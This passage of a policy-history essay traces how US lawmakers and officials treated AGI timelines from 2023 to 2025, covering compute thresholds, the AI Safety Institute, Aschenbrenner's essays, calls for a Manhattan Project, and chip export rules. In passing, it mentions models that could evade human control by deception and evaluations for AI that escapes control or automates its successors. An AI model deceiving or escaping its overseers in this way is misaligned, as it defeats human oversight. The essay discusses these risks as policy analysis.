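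Another guest was Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley group Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. A hostile opinion piece in The Daily Beast reported that Schumer asked guests for their "p(doom)", Bay Area slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

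So senators had heard the most pessimistic version of the idea and repeated some of its vocabulary, but this tells us little about what they believed. Lawmakers could also worry about AI without expecting AGI soon. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Representative Don Beyer, who argued that a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was enough to take seriously. His argument is about the stakes and would be just as reasonable if AGI were fifty years away. The December forum also came five weeks after President Biden had signed his main order on AI, so it cannot have influenced the order.

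### The order and its threshold

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security. Blumenthal called these "unspecific and unenforceable". Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, made some of the promises mandatory. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Companies training the most powerful models had to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require companies to get a licence or their models to pass a test.

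The order had to define a powerful model before anyone had built one. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A company with 25,000 chips, each achieving an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million, so the rule would affect only a handful of companies. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, and the same chips would reach it in under three hours.

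The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The general threshold was about five times higher, so officials were aiming at the next generation. Amodei had told the Senate that the number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, and that chip speed doubled every one to two years. Together, these rates imply that training computation would grow about three- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a developer starting from GPT-4's scale would cross the threshold in roughly 8 to 19 months.

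A threshold of this kind assumes that computing power is a good guide to danger, and that the danger will first appear in the largest models. The first assumption becomes less accurate over time. Amodei also estimated that better algorithms doubled efficiency every year. If so, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, which is less than GPT-4 used. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra computing power, or give it more time to compute its answers. The order allowed the Commerce Department to revise the threshold, but the department would have to keep doing so.

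Bengio had asked in July for the registration of models above a set amount of computing power, and Russell had suggested something similar for large training runs. Both proposals came early enough to have influenced the order, but so did others, including the licensing plan that RAND's Jeff Alstott circulated in April. RAND's part in drafting the order is better evidence that the safety network's ideas reached the text. Biden also had other sources. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest Mission: Impossible film, which has a rogue AI as its villain, and found more to worry about. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) had listed the film among those that wrongly teach people to fear machines' consciousness rather than their competence.

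The order never mentions AGI, but its definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control by deception, as well as models that help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It seems very likely that officials expected much more capable models within a year or two, because a reporting threshold above every existing model makes little sense otherwise. They didn't have to expect AGI to set one, and reporting takes little enough effort to be worth requiring even if progress turns out to be slow.

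### A safety institute and a disputed appointment

Two days after the order, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and was to develop tests for advanced models. Amodei had recommended NIST to the Senate in July, but this is weak evidence of his influence, since NIST had already published guidance on AI risk and was the obvious place for the institute. The institute could not force a company to hand over a model, and it had little money. Schumer promised it $10 million, according to The Daily Beast, less than a tenth of the cost of the training run in the example above.

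In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported a revolt among NIST staff over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. He had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, and had founded the Alignment Research Center. Amodei had told senators that the center was already designing tests for AI that escapes control. Christiano's opponents feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity.

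The Daily Beast reported that Christiano thought the odds of AI wiping out humanity were 50/50. He had talked in an interview about a 50/50 chance of "doom", but he was more careful in the figures he published in April 2023. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, and the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%. Neither figure is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

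Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed him head of AI safety that April. His qualifications were hard to dispute, because very few people had designed such tests. But most of them had entered the field because they were worried about AI, so the government could hardly hire experts who did not share that worry. The best protection was to publish methods that sceptics could check.

### Did future risks crowd out present ones?

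The appointment intensified a complaint Deborah Raji and others had made in 2023, that speculation about extinction was drawing attention away from the harms AI already causes. The hearings don't support this claim very well. After Amodei warned about bioweapons, Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked how musicians would make a living.

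Biden's order covered both present harms and risks from future models, but critics had a point that its measures on present harms were weaker. Much of its text told agencies to act on discrimination in housing and criminal justice, on workers' rights and on privacy. On these issues it mostly called for guidance and set rules for the government's own use of AI, while its toughest demands on developers concerned models that did not yet exist. Part of the reason is legal, since a president can invoke emergency powers for national defence but has no comparable powers over biased hiring software. Whatever officials thought about timelines, describing AI as a security threat was the easiest way to impose requirements on companies without Congress.

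### The Senate asks what AGI is

Congress, too, paid more attention to the weapons risks than to loss of control. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for overseeing the most powerful models, again using 10²⁶ operations as part of the test for which models to cover. It addressed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, the same four that Amodei had listed in July 2023. Security officials had worried about all four for years, so he was probably not the only source. Wasil and Durgin quote the senators as writing that advanced AI "could one day" help someone develop such weapons. The senators did not repeat Amodei's estimate of two to three years.

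A month later, in May 2024, Schumer published a roadmap for AI legislation with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, the three senators who had organised the forums with him. It included a passage on AGI and a call for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI, a figure the senators took from Eric Schmidt's commission. They noted that people did not agree on what AGI was or how to tell when it had arrived. In the passage that Wasil and Durgin reproduce, they encouraged committees to define AGI with the help of experts, to assess "both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to base policy on the answers.

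This sequence was sensible and committed nobody to a date. Two of the four senators had Horizon fellows working for them on AI, so the fellows may have helped to get AGI into the roadmap, but Bourgon, Russell and the company executives had all had the chance to raise it in person. In December 2025, Congress departed from the senators' proposed sequence by telling the Pentagon to plan for AGI without first defining the term.

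## Situational Awareness and the call for a Manhattan Project, 2024

In June 2024, a few weeks after the senators had asked committees to assess how likely AGI was, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of online essays. It argued that the United States was on course for AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, and that the government would end up in charge of both. Aschenbrenner thought perhaps a few hundred people understood this, most of them in San Francisco.

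Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX cryptocurrency exchange's charitable fund, which supported effective altruist causes, and then on OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, among others, for "formative discussions". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said the real reason was a memo warning that the company could not keep its secrets from foreign spies. OpenAI denied this.

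### Straight lines to 2027

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and that better algorithms added the same amount. He then added "unhobbling", his word for fairly cheap changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or browsing the web. Changes like these had raised GPT-4's success rate on METR's tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

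Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by the end of 2027 could produce AI able to do the whole job of an AI researcher, which was his definition of AGI.

Aschenbrenner's headline figure of 100,000 is a little generous, because two trends of half an order of magnitude a year multiply to 10,000 over four years. Most of the difference comes from his assumption, which he called plausible, that companies will build their largest computers faster than the trend. The comparison with schoolchildren is a bigger problem, because nobody can calculate whether 100,000 times more effective computing power would produce a competent researcher. Aschenbrenner also admitted that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

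Aschenbrenner has predicted some specifics well. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with foreseeing models that think much longer before they answer, a few months before OpenAI released o1, the first prominent example.

In an addendum, Aschenbrenner argued that people should spread their uncertainty about AGI over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. He expected developers to increase it by about ten orders of magnitude this decade, after which they could no longer afford to grow it so fast. AGI would therefore probably arrive by the early 2030s, and if it didn't, it might take a very long time. An official who accepted this argument would need plans for both cases, but the essays describe only early arrival in detail.

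### From automated research to military dominance

The next step in Aschenbrenner's argument is recursive self-improvement. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculated that the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumed that a million times more labour would speed up research only tenfold, because experiments would still need scarce chips. That would be enough to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year.

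Even a tenfold speed-up requires nearly complete automation. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the other 30% at the old speed, research would go only 3.3 times faster. Reaching ten times would require AI to do at least 90% of the work. Aschenbrenner thought the last 10% might be especially hard and allowed a couple of years for it. He also relayed a friend's objection that tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute rather little to progress at the leading companies, which suggests that extra researchers are of limited use without chips.

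This step doesn't depend on the 2027 date. The loop could work just as well in 2040, although by then more countries might have enough chips to run one.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compared the military effect of this acceleration to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He argued that if superintelligence produced decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. He thought such a lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, by finding its submarines and sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones.

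The Gulf War comparison leaves out manufacturing. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, whereas a weapon designed in a datacentre still has to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner answered that robots would build the factories, so his argument depends on an industrial explosion as well as an intelligence explosion, unless hacking alone is enough to disable an enemy's forces. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack while it still had one, and Aschenbrenner wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous".

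The case for racing to build advanced AI first depends heavily on how large an advantage the winner would gain. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* contrasts Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough power for complete world domination, with Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority", which he treated as one source of bargaining power. The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it is a much weaker reason to take large risks to get there first.

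### Stolen models and "The Project"

Aschenbrenner argued that American companies would still lose their lead if China could steal their work. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. A finished model is a large file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model. The methods for building one are even easier to steal, since an employee could explain many of them in a conversation. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of the leading companies, but it placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered some chance of defending against the most capable states.

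RAND researchers have since supported part of this, reporting that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of secrets could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power. That eightfold saving is close to the lower end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of 10 to 100 times.

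Of all the steps, protecting AGI from theft depends most on when AGI arrives. Keeping out a determined intelligence agency takes isolated datacentres, vetted staff and new hardware, which need years of preparation, so the work must start immediately if AGI is three years away. If it is fifteen years away, companies could begin with the precautions that secretive trading firms already take, which would be worthwhile in any case. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* compares the task with maintaining secrecy at Los Alamos, the hidden town where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Soviet spies still obtained the design, so the comparison is not entirely reassuring.

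Aschenbrenner concluded in *The Project* that the government would take over AGI development. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some kind of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that Congress would spend trillions of dollars. He thought that people proposing licences and safety standards were "making a category error".

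Although Aschenbrenner described all this as a forecast, not a recommendation, he was also giving advice when he called the project the only sane option and wrote that an earlier start seemed better. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI is coming and will matter greatly to the military, but denies that a government takeover follows. This seems right, since the government could pay for better security and buy military systems without running the research. Aschenbrenner's conclusion also depends on AI developing quickly, and he granted that regulation might be appropriate if it developed more slowly. Kannegieter (2024) criticized this dependence in *AI Timelines and National Security*, arguing that the desperate measures of a race become unnecessary if AGI comes later.

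### What Washington took from the essays

The essays spread quickly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the essays relied on a lot of speculation but listed ten takeaways and called the series a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley. Ivanka Trump praised the series on social media that September. Fortune later reported that policymakers and national security officials had passed it around, but didn't name any. This is decent evidence that officials had heard the argument, but we can't tell from it how many believed them.

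Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, read the essays and thought "some general or national security person" would decide they required action. By 2025 he was worried about what that action would be, because the most influential people in Washington on AI now wanted to go faster. He told Fortune that these people would use the essays whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

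Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to move quickly, but also to have time to make its systems safe. He argued that a lead of two years over China, rather than two months, would let it delay by perhaps six months at a critical moment to do so. Amodei had made the same argument to the Senate in 2023 when he asked for "breathing room". The safety part of the argument is easy to leave out because "we must beat China" makes sense without it.

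Some of Aschenbrenner's former allies thought he had sold out. He had launched a hedge fund that bet on AGI, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. The fund gave him a reason to want investors to believe his forecast. But his spokesperson said he had put almost all of his own money into the fund, so he probably believed the forecast himself.

### The commission's first recommendation

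On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission advises Congress, which created it in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China.

The commissioners' two specific requests were authority for the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and a Pentagon "DX" rating for the AI industry's supplies. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, so a datacentre could get equipment such as electrical transformers before ordinary customers. The commissioners gave no date, budget or safety conditions.

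The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report defined AGI as "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which leaves unclear when the proposed programme would have succeeded. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted the second part with "usurp" in place of "surpass", which suggests a different goal.

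Critics found more mistakes in the full 793-page report. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the pages on AI. Such a check matters more in a plan for a national crash programme than in most reports, though the errors don't refute the case for a race.

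The evidence about China is a more serious problem. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's report offers no evidence for his claim and mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the American programme. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck", but the commission was referring to emerging technologies in general. Aschenbrenner had been more careful, writing about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI and admitting that he didn't know its intentions.

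Helberg was the recommendation's most quoted defender, but he probably didn't originate it. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table". All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations together, so some may not have been enthusiastic about this one.

Congress did little with the commission's report. Commissioners were still presenting it to lawmakers and officials in February 2025, when Congress was busy with a budget bill. When members legislated on AGI that December, they told the Pentagon to set up a planning committee, a much smaller step than a Manhattan Project.

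### Did the essays cause the recommendation?

*Situational Awareness* came out early enough to have influenced the commission's report, which was current to 11 October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner published. But the two texts overlap less than their shared comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests.

| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The recommendation, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Manhattan Project | Manhattan Project |
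| Method | Contracts and a merger of the leading companies | Multiyear contracts and priority for supplies |
| Date for AGI | About 2027 | None |
| Automated AI research | The reason a short lead matters | Not mentioned |
| Theft from AI companies | Perhaps the most urgent problem | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | A reason to want a long lead | Not mentioned |

The Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any large, secret or urgent research, so its use is weak evidence that the recommendation borrowed from the essays. The contracts are a better match, but Kuiken explained them to Axios by saying that the Apollo and Manhattan programmes had also used contractors. The essays' distinctive ideas were automated research and the security of model files, and the recommendation includes neither.

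The commissioners could have got the idea elsewhere. Kuiken had been national security adviser to Senator Schumer, whose forums had discussed AGI in 2023. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt set up to continue the work of his AI commission, had moved towards a national push for AGI in a May 2024 blueprint, before Aschenbrenner published. The project was an established Washington voice on competition with China, and the commissioners would have known it well.

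The essays probably made the idea more familiar and may have suggested the name. The commission might well have made a similar recommendation without them. An account from Kuiken or the staff who drafted the recommendation could change this judgement, but he credits nobody else in his interview with Axios.

### Gladstone's change of remedy

Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on AI risk, changed its proposed remedy while its fears stayed much the same. In March 2024 it published an action plan that the State Department had commissioned but did not endorse. Gladstone warned about the use of AI as a weapon and about loss of control over it, which it thought could threaten human extinction. It proposed a new federal agency and licences for training models above a set amount of computing power, much as witnesses had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

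In 2025, Gladstone's Jeremie and Edouard Harris published *America's Superintelligence Project*, about how the United States could secure a national effort to build superintelligence. They thought China and other powers had probably already penetrated the leading American AI companies. They warned that a project using existing suppliers would risk putting Chinese "trojan horses" into the datacentres. The brothers were still concerned about loss of control, and they discussed AI control along with espionage in *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview about the report on The Cognitive Revolution.

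Politics may explain part of the change, since the new administration had no interest in licensing. But the Harrises could also have moved from the first position to the second without changing their minds about the danger. A model dangerous enough to need a licence also needs protection from theft, and only a government can protect it from another government.

Short timelines make such a project look both necessary and impossible. The Harrises wrote that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, "time we may not have". If AGI is two or three years away, the government would have to build the project with equipment the Harrises distrusted.

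They also cited the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and *Situational Awareness* close together. Within a year, a former OpenAI researcher's forecast and a recommendation from Congress's advisers were supporting the same argument. The commission had added no evidence about when AGI would arrive, but a reader could easily take its recommendation as independent confirmation of the forecast. Others began to plan the details of such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

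### Can a race create its own danger?

Critics of the race framing mainly object that China was not racing and that an American race might lead it to start. China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were for an industry of ordinary size and it did not propose building AGI. The plan also predates modern language models, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. The critics compare Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

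Kuiken replied that the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to report that it had fallen behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to alarm American investors. It showed that Chinese developers were closer than many people had thought. However, a good model from one company isn't evidence of a state programme to build AGI.

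The second objection is harder to answer. To see why, suppose an American official scores the four possible outcomes from 0 to 100, using these invented numbers.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 90 | 10 |
| United States races | 70 | 30 |

If both countries hold back, they have time to make AI safe. If only one races, it gains the advantage but hurries. If China has a 55% chance of racing whatever the United States does, racing scores 48 on average and holding back scores 46, so the official should race. But if an American race raises that chance to 80%, racing scores only 38, and the official should hold back. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement described this effect to Fortune, saying that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

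Aschenbrenner would dispute the score of 90 for mutual restraint. He thought a treaty was "fanciful" because a country could break it in secret and gain a decisive advantage within months. If mutual restraint is so fragile that it should score only 60, racing is better whatever China does. He also expected American progress in AI to alert the Chinese government to the technology's importance without any announcement from Washington. He may be right, but China could learn something about American intentions from an official commission's public call for a race that it could not learn from a new chatbot.

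Axios also asked Kuiken whether the winner could control what it had built. He acknowledged "risks along the way", but mainly answered that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less which country builds it first.

How soon AGI arrives affects how long the United States can wait for better evidence about China. If AGI is fifteen years away, US intelligence agencies can look for signs of a Chinese crash programme, such as enormous datacentres or researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and the government can respond if they find any. But the United States could lose by waiting for proof if AGI is three years away and a lead of months is decisive. Short timelines therefore make weak evidence about China seem sufficient to act on.

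## The Biden administration's security strategy, October 2024 to January 2025

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, less than four weeks before the China commission called for a Manhattan Project. His 2023 executive order had required the memorandum, and officials told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) that they had spent about a year on it. They started well before Aschenbrenner published his essays, so the essays can't have prompted the memorandum, though they may have affected later drafts.

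In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration published a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most of the world could buy. In March, Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's adviser on AI, said publicly that he expected something close to AGI within a few years.

### What officials assumed about the pace

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the "foundational drivers" of recent progress "show little sign of abating". It lists better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger training datasets. Genewein and colleagues multiply the first three to get roughly tenfold growth a year. The memorandum gives no growth rate or date for human-level AI, and concludes only that AI "may continue to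 become more powerful and general-purpose".

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the memorandum that day to military and intelligence officers. He said he had spent four years asking company chiefs, researchers and campaigners what to expect, and that they disagreed (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). Some expected AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought progress had plateaued or soon would, so applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan took neither side and wanted the government to be ready for every possibility "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond".

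Sullivan described the forecasts much more faithfully than Blumenthal had in 2023. He kept their uncertainty, and his phrase "building on themselves" at least hints at recursive self-improvement.

One of his requests, however, was more consistent with the faster forecasts. He warned that the United States could fall behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power" in the next few years. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, and the whole country uses a little under 500 on average. Wide use of existing AI would also take a lot of electricity, but building on that scale would make little sense if the technology were about to stall.

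By January, Sullivan sounded more alarmed. When reporters asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration, he chose the "breathtaking speed" of AI over China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*.

### What agencies had to do

The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long. These were its main instructions on testing, security, energy and adoption, with deadlines counted from the day Biden signed it.

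| Area | Instruction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The AI Safety Institute tests at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperate | 22 April 2025 |
| Testing | The National Security Agency prepares secret tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department prepares tests of nuclear risks | 21 February 2025 |
| Lab security | Intelligence officials review whether their priorities cover foreign spying on the AI industry | 22 January 2025 |
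| Lab security | Agencies list the weak points in the AI supply chain that foreign states could attack | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy | The White House chief of staff's office coordinates faster permits for datacentres, clean power and transmission lines | None |
| Adoption | Defence and intelligence officials recommend simpler rules for buying AI | 22 May 2025 |
| Adoption | Departments issue guidance on managing the risks of AI in national security systems | 22 April 2025 |

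Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Agencies had to finish only two of the tasks with deadlines before then, and both involved setting up a committee. The next president would therefore decide whether to carry out most of the strategy.

Under the testing plan, the institute was to check whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts by themselves. The most distinctive instruction was to check whether models could automate the "development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". This is close to the idea of AI building its successors, which Congress left out of its AGI provision a year later. Few people outside the AI companies and safety groups were discussing that idea in 2024, so the phrase probably came from them, directly or through the institute's staff. Its inclusion doesn't show that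 officials expected the danger soon, because adding an item to a voluntary test takes little effort.

Officials shared the worry that models would be stolen. They offered companies intelligence and advice but did not order them to protect anything. Anyone who agreed with Aschenbrenner that companies were about to leak the secrets of AGI would have found this far too weak.

Sullivan put more emphasis on adoption. He worried that the United States could "have the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". This worry fits forecasts of slower AI progress at least as well as forecasts of faster progress, since if progress stalls, most of what remains to be done is to use existing AI well.

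### Three groups of countries

The administration released the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025. It extended chip export controls, which had covered China and a few dozen other countries, to most of the world. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without restriction. Adversaries such as China remained blocked. Each country in the middle group could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips in total through 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with the United States. Companies from these countries could get more if they met security standards and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

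Large cloud companies could get general permission to build in most countries, within limits. For example, an American company with a million chips had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put no more than 250,000 outside the allied group. It could put no more than 70,000 in any one country in the middle group. The 70,000 limit was higher than the ordinary national cap, so the rule favoured American companies over local buyers.

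The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. No existing model had reached the threshold, which would rise automatically as freely published models improved. The rule exempted models whose developers publish their weights, since restricting exports of files that anyone can download would achieve little.

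### Why the next few years mattered

The case for the rule depends partly on how soon AI becomes decisive. The rule's benefit, keeping the largest datacentres in the United States and allied countries, would come quickly. Its main drawback would come later, when countries that resented the caps could buy Chinese chips instead. American officials argued that China had few to spare, and Huawei did not appear to have built any datacentres abroad with its own advanced chips. If AI becomes decisive by 2028, losing those customers in the 2030s will hardly matter. If it takes twenty years, the United States will have used up its leverage early and helped Chinese chipmakers find buyers.

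The caps also make more sense if training runs keep growing, because otherwise they would do little. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the 2023 order, 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, so a country at its cap could have trained a model as large as any that existed when the rule came out. But if the largest runs tripled in size every year for three years, matching them with the same chips would take more than four years. Better algorithms would weaken this effect over time, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* warned that the caps risked becoming obsolete.

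Officials also had a more ordinary reason for the rule, which was to avoid negotiating over each buyer separately. In 2023 they had begun to require licences for chip sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, because they feared that Chinese users would rent the chips remotely or obtain them through shell companies. The Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to drop its Chinese investments and remove its Huawei equipment. Officials would have wanted a general rule even if they had expected AGI in 2050, though perhaps one with looser caps.

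The companies' positions mostly followed their interests. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Oracle, which rents out computing power, lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese AI developers, and Matt Pottinger, a security official from Trump's first term, praised the approach in The Wall Street Journal. Amodei had been asking for tighter chip controls since 2023, but this public endorsement came only days before the rule was published, too late to have done much to shape it.

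Foreign governments had stronger grounds for complaint. Almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle group, as was India, which American officials were courting as a partner against China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the rule "a technocratic tour de force" but doubts that it was worth the damage to allies and partners.

### Ben Buchanan explains what he saw

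Buchanan gave the fullest public account of the beliefs behind these policies on 4 March 2025, six weeks after he left the White House, when he spoke to the New York Times columnist Klein (2025) in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He had come to government from Georgetown and CSET, and worked on technology at the National Security Council before becoming Biden's special adviser for AI.

Klein opened by saying that people in AI companies and government now expected AGI within two to three years. Buchanan, who was more careful, expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", but disliked the term AGI. When Klein asked him what he meant, he described a system that could do almost any cognitive task a human can. He didn't know whether "we'll quite see that in the next four years or so", though he expected something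 like it. The headline presented this as knowledge that AGI was coming. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* is closer to what he said, reporting that he thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade.

Buchanan cited "trend lines that looked very clear" from inside the White House. His examples were mostly public, such as improvements in AI models and the progress of DeepSeek, which his colleagues had followed since late 2023. He didn't say which trends he meant or mention any secret discovery.

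Buchanan defended chip controls as a way to slow China while the United States spent its lead "on safety and coordination and not rushing ahead". Amodei and Aschenbrenner wanted a lead for the same reason, so the safety half of the argument, which the China commission dropped, had reached at least one senior official. Klein objected that cutting off a rival's chips was bound to look hostile and might make China compete harder. Buchanan accepted that the Chinese government might see the controls that way but did not regret them, and pointed out that he had also flown to Geneva to talk to its officials about AI safety.

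Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on jobs. Buchanan expected a large effect and shared Klein's doubts about retraining, the usual answer. White House staff had consulted economists, but Buchanan called this "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Any serious response would need Congress, which wasn't going to act. The staff also did not expect the disruption during Biden's term. Buchanan argued more generally that someone can see a technology coming without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027.

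That is a fair defence of not regulating early, but a weak one for having so little ready on jobs. Drafting options for a sudden rise in unemployment takes little effort and doesn't need a vote. It is surprising that officials had none to leave their successors if they thought AI might replace much office work within four years. They may have believed the forecast without quite treating it as real. Buchanan admitted that he too found it hard, in Klein's words, "to mentally live in the world of it".

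### Had the companies persuaded them?

One reading of Buchanan's account is that officials adopted the AI companies' forecasts. Company leaders had regular access to the White House, and Buchanan recalled their message as "It's coming much sooner than you think." He said they rarely lobbied him for particular policies, and that the nearest thing to a request was for a lot more electricity. The clearest match between what the companies wanted and what the administration did was an order Biden signed in his last week or so in office to speed up power and datacentre construction.

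The other reading is that officials saw the trends for themselves. Buchanan had worked at CSET, so he had little need for a chief executive to explain why computing power mattered. The administration had imposed its first chip controls before ChatGPT came out. Buchanan said that the companies had no warning of the 2023 requirement to share their safety tests and that some disliked it, which would be surprising if they were directing policy. Sullivan had listened to the same companies and still gave the sceptics equal time.

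Both readings are probably partly right. Officials could check for themselves that computing power and test scores were rising. But those trends don't show when AI will be able to do almost any cognitive task, and the most confident forecasts of that had come from people at the companies or in the safety groups around them. CSET wasn't a fully separate source either, since Open Philanthropy had funded most of it. Internal assessments from 2022 and 2023 would help show whether officials had formed their view before the companies pressed it on them.

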